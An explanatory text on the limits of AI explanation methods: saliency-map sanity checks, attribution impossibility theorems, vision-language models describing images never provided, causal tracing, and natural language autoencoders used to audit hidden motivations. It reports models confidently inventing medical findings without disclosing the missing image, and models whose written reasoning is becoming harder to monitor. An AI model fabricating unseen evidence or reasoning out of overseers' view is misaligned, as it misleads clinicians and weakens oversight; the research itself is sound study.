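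Scrambling a network's weights may also change a gradient map partly by adding noise. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), scrambling may make the network's output less smooth, which makes its gradients noisier. The paper otherwise supports the 2018 results, since every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responded to scrambling.

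A more basic objection is that the result depends on the images. If a photograph shows one object on a plain background, maps for a trained and a scrambled network may both highlight the object because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests with two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so a good map should highlight a different object for each. Guided Backpropagation and the simple gradient both passed this test, and Guided Backpropagation's maps also differed visibly from those of a random network.

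The two results are compatible if Guided Backpropagation can identify which object mattered but adds edges within it that don't depend on the network. If so, an inspector could use it to tell whether a classifier relies on the dog or the background, but not whether it relies on the dog's ears. The newer test has the advantage that the researchers know which object determines the label, whereas in ordinary use nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

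Driver assistance relies on detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, so results for classifiers may not apply to them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both randomisation tests to detectors.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some saliency methods come with mathematical guarantees, which might seem to make them safer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that two of the most popular guarantees do not help with questions such as whether a model depends on a hospital's tag on an X-ray. An attribution method gives each feature of an input, such as a pixel, a number for its contribution to the output. The theorems cover methods with two properties:

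- Completeness means that the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as an all-black image.
- Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the number it would get if it were the only one.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both. An invented example shows why this is a weakness. Three models respond to the brightness of a tag on an X-ray. The tag's brightness is 0.8, and the baseline is 0.

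| Brightness of the tag | 0 (baseline) | 0.7 | 0.8 (this X-ray) | 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Output of model C | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, even though a slightly brighter tag would change B's output but not A's. Model C gets an attribution of zero but is as sensitive to the tag as B.

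The main theorem generalises this. Suppose an inspector uses some rule to decide from the attribution whether a model is sensitive to a small change in the tag. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that her worst-case probabilities of correctly identifying a sensitive model and an insensitive one add up to at most 1, which she could achieve by tossing a coin.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that interest the inspector. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way near this input and differently further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

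The theorem rules out a guarantee for all models of this kind, but individual attributions may still be right, and training might in practice produce models for which attributions work better. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images. They tested whether attributions could identify the pixels a network was sensitive to, or predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. So did the simple gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which approximates the model with a simpler one near the input.

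This experiment is a harsh test of saliency maps because it evaluates them on single pixels, whereas people read the maps by region. A method might be wrong about individual pixels and still correctly show that the evidence was in the background. But the theorem also applies to groups of features, so looking at regions does not restore the guarantee.

The theorem does not apply to the simple gradient, which correctly shows how sensitive the output is to sufficiently small changes. It also does not apply to Grad-CAM, whose values need not add up to a difference in output. However, neither method is guaranteed to show the effect of larger changes, such as removing the tag.

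Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature repeatedly and recording what the model does. If the limit on how fast the output can change is known, an inspector can calculate how many trials she needs. In their example, she needs roughly 20,000 trials to find out, with over 90% reliability, whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels can move the output by more than 1%. By the same formula, a single pixel would take five trials. The number of trials rises steeply with the number of pixels because she has to search combinations of them.

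*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that, if equally good models can rely on correlated features differently, no ranking of those features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair in order) at once. For example, if one hospital's X-rays always have both a tag and a dark border, one version of a model may learn to use the tag and a retrained version the border. A ranking that is faithful to each version has to change between them, so it is not stable. An operator who has learned from an explanation which cue the model uses may therefore be wrong after the next update, even if the model's accuracy is the same.

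### Written explanations when there is no image

Written explanations can name a property such as tail lights, but a vision-language model can write a detailed description without any visual evidence. In an earlier experiment, models given grey pictures named colours they could not have recognised. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models no picture in *Mirage*.

Researchers asked models 200 questions about images that had not been provided, such as what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. On average, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, without mentioning that they had no image. When the researchers added the kind of instructions often used to test models, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

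When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose medical images that had not been provided, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose. Common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, a clinician may therefore receive an alarming diagnosis with a coherent explanation and no sign in the text that the image was missing.

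Models also answered many standard test questions correctly without the images. The table compares accuracy with and without images, calculated from the published counts.

| Test | GPT-5.1, with images | GPT-5.1, without | Gemini-3-Pro, with images | Gemini-3-Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 77.8% | 37.9% |
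| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 81.0% | 44.6% |

Asadi and colleagues report that across six tests, models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average without images, and that their scores without images were always larger than the gain from adding them. These counts are less extreme, with GPT-5.1 keeping 63 to 71% of its accuracy and Gemini-3-Pro keeping 47 to 55%. On the first two tests, images added more to Gemini-3-Pro's score than it earned without them. Guessing would also earn about 20% on those two tests, which have five options per question. Even so, wording and general knowledge clearly account for many correct answers that seem to require an image.

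GPT-5.1 was less accurate on most types of question when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they did not tell it. Developers who use such guesses to find questions that do not need an image will therefore miss some.

The researchers then trained a small language model, which could not process images, on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A convincing explanation of an X-ray is therefore not evidence that the model used the X-ray.

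A model might describe an X-ray from its pixels when it has them and invent a description only when it does not, so these experiments do not show that explanations are false when an image is present. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images. Engineers can test whether a model uses an image by asking the same question with and without it. If the answers have the same distribution, the model isn't using the image for that question. If they differ, the image affects the answer, but the stated reason may still be wrong. To test a claim that a model recognised a car by its tail lights, engineers would have to edit out the lights and leave everything else unchanged.

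Some of these failures may be preventable. In a companion study, the researchers built a system for heart images that compares each model's answers with the answers it gives when the question is altered and when the image is removed. The system as a whole stopped describing images it had not been given and kept its diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still described them.

### Tracing which parts of an image matter

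Causal tracing tests which visual information drives an answer without relying on the model's own account. In a typical version, researchers corrupt the input, then restore the model's original internal values one part at a time to see which ones bring back the original answer. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied causal tracing to the part of vision-language models that processes images. These models divide an image into patches and represent each with a token, a list of numbers. The tokens with the most influence on the answer often lay outside the relevant object, and larger models showed a similar pattern.

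An accurate map of influential tokens can highlight the road when a model detects a car, for at least two possible reasons. The model may infer the car from the road around it, or its layers may have moved information about the car into tokens that started out representing the road. Only in the first case would it be right to conclude that the model relied on the road.

A map drawn from a model's later layers shows where something is in the scene only if positions in those layers still match positions in the image. Grad-CAM relies on this match in the last convolutional layer, which is reasonable for the networks it was developed for. In models that exchange information freely between patches, a map can be faithful to the internal calculation and still mislead an operator about the scene. A written reason that correctly mentions a car could then seem to contradict an equally accurate map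 that highlights a different part of the image.

### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also translate a model's internal activity into words instead of asking the model to explain itself. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such method for language models. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, which is a list of numbers that the model computes while processing text. A second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

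The reconstruction provides a check that ordinary written explanations lack, because a description unrelated to the activation would be of little use to the second copy. The check is indirect, however, because a description could contain enough correct information for a good reconstruction and also include invented details. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. They still found that descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they evaluated.

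In one test, an automated investigator had to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with the translations and in less than 3% with other tools. The translations contained useful information, but the investigator still failed most of the time.

Anthropic warns that the translations can be wrong. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text the model had processed. Such errors are easy to catch by rereading the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes rather than trusting single statements, and try to confirm what they find by other methods. Translating also takes a lot of computation, because each activation requires hundreds of words or word fragments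 of output. Anthropic's examples involve text, so they do not show whether the method could identify the visual cue behind a diagnosis.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully explain how neural networks work to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a growing need to investigate why models misbehave, and the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. By May 2026 Anthropic had used the translations for this purpose when auditing two models before deployment, but it considered them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

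Another reason for the shift is that written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. This makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect internal activity directly. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings concern language models in general, not perception. But if they also apply to questions about images, a radiologist who reads a model's reasoning may see less of what determined the diagnosis, even if every sentence is true.
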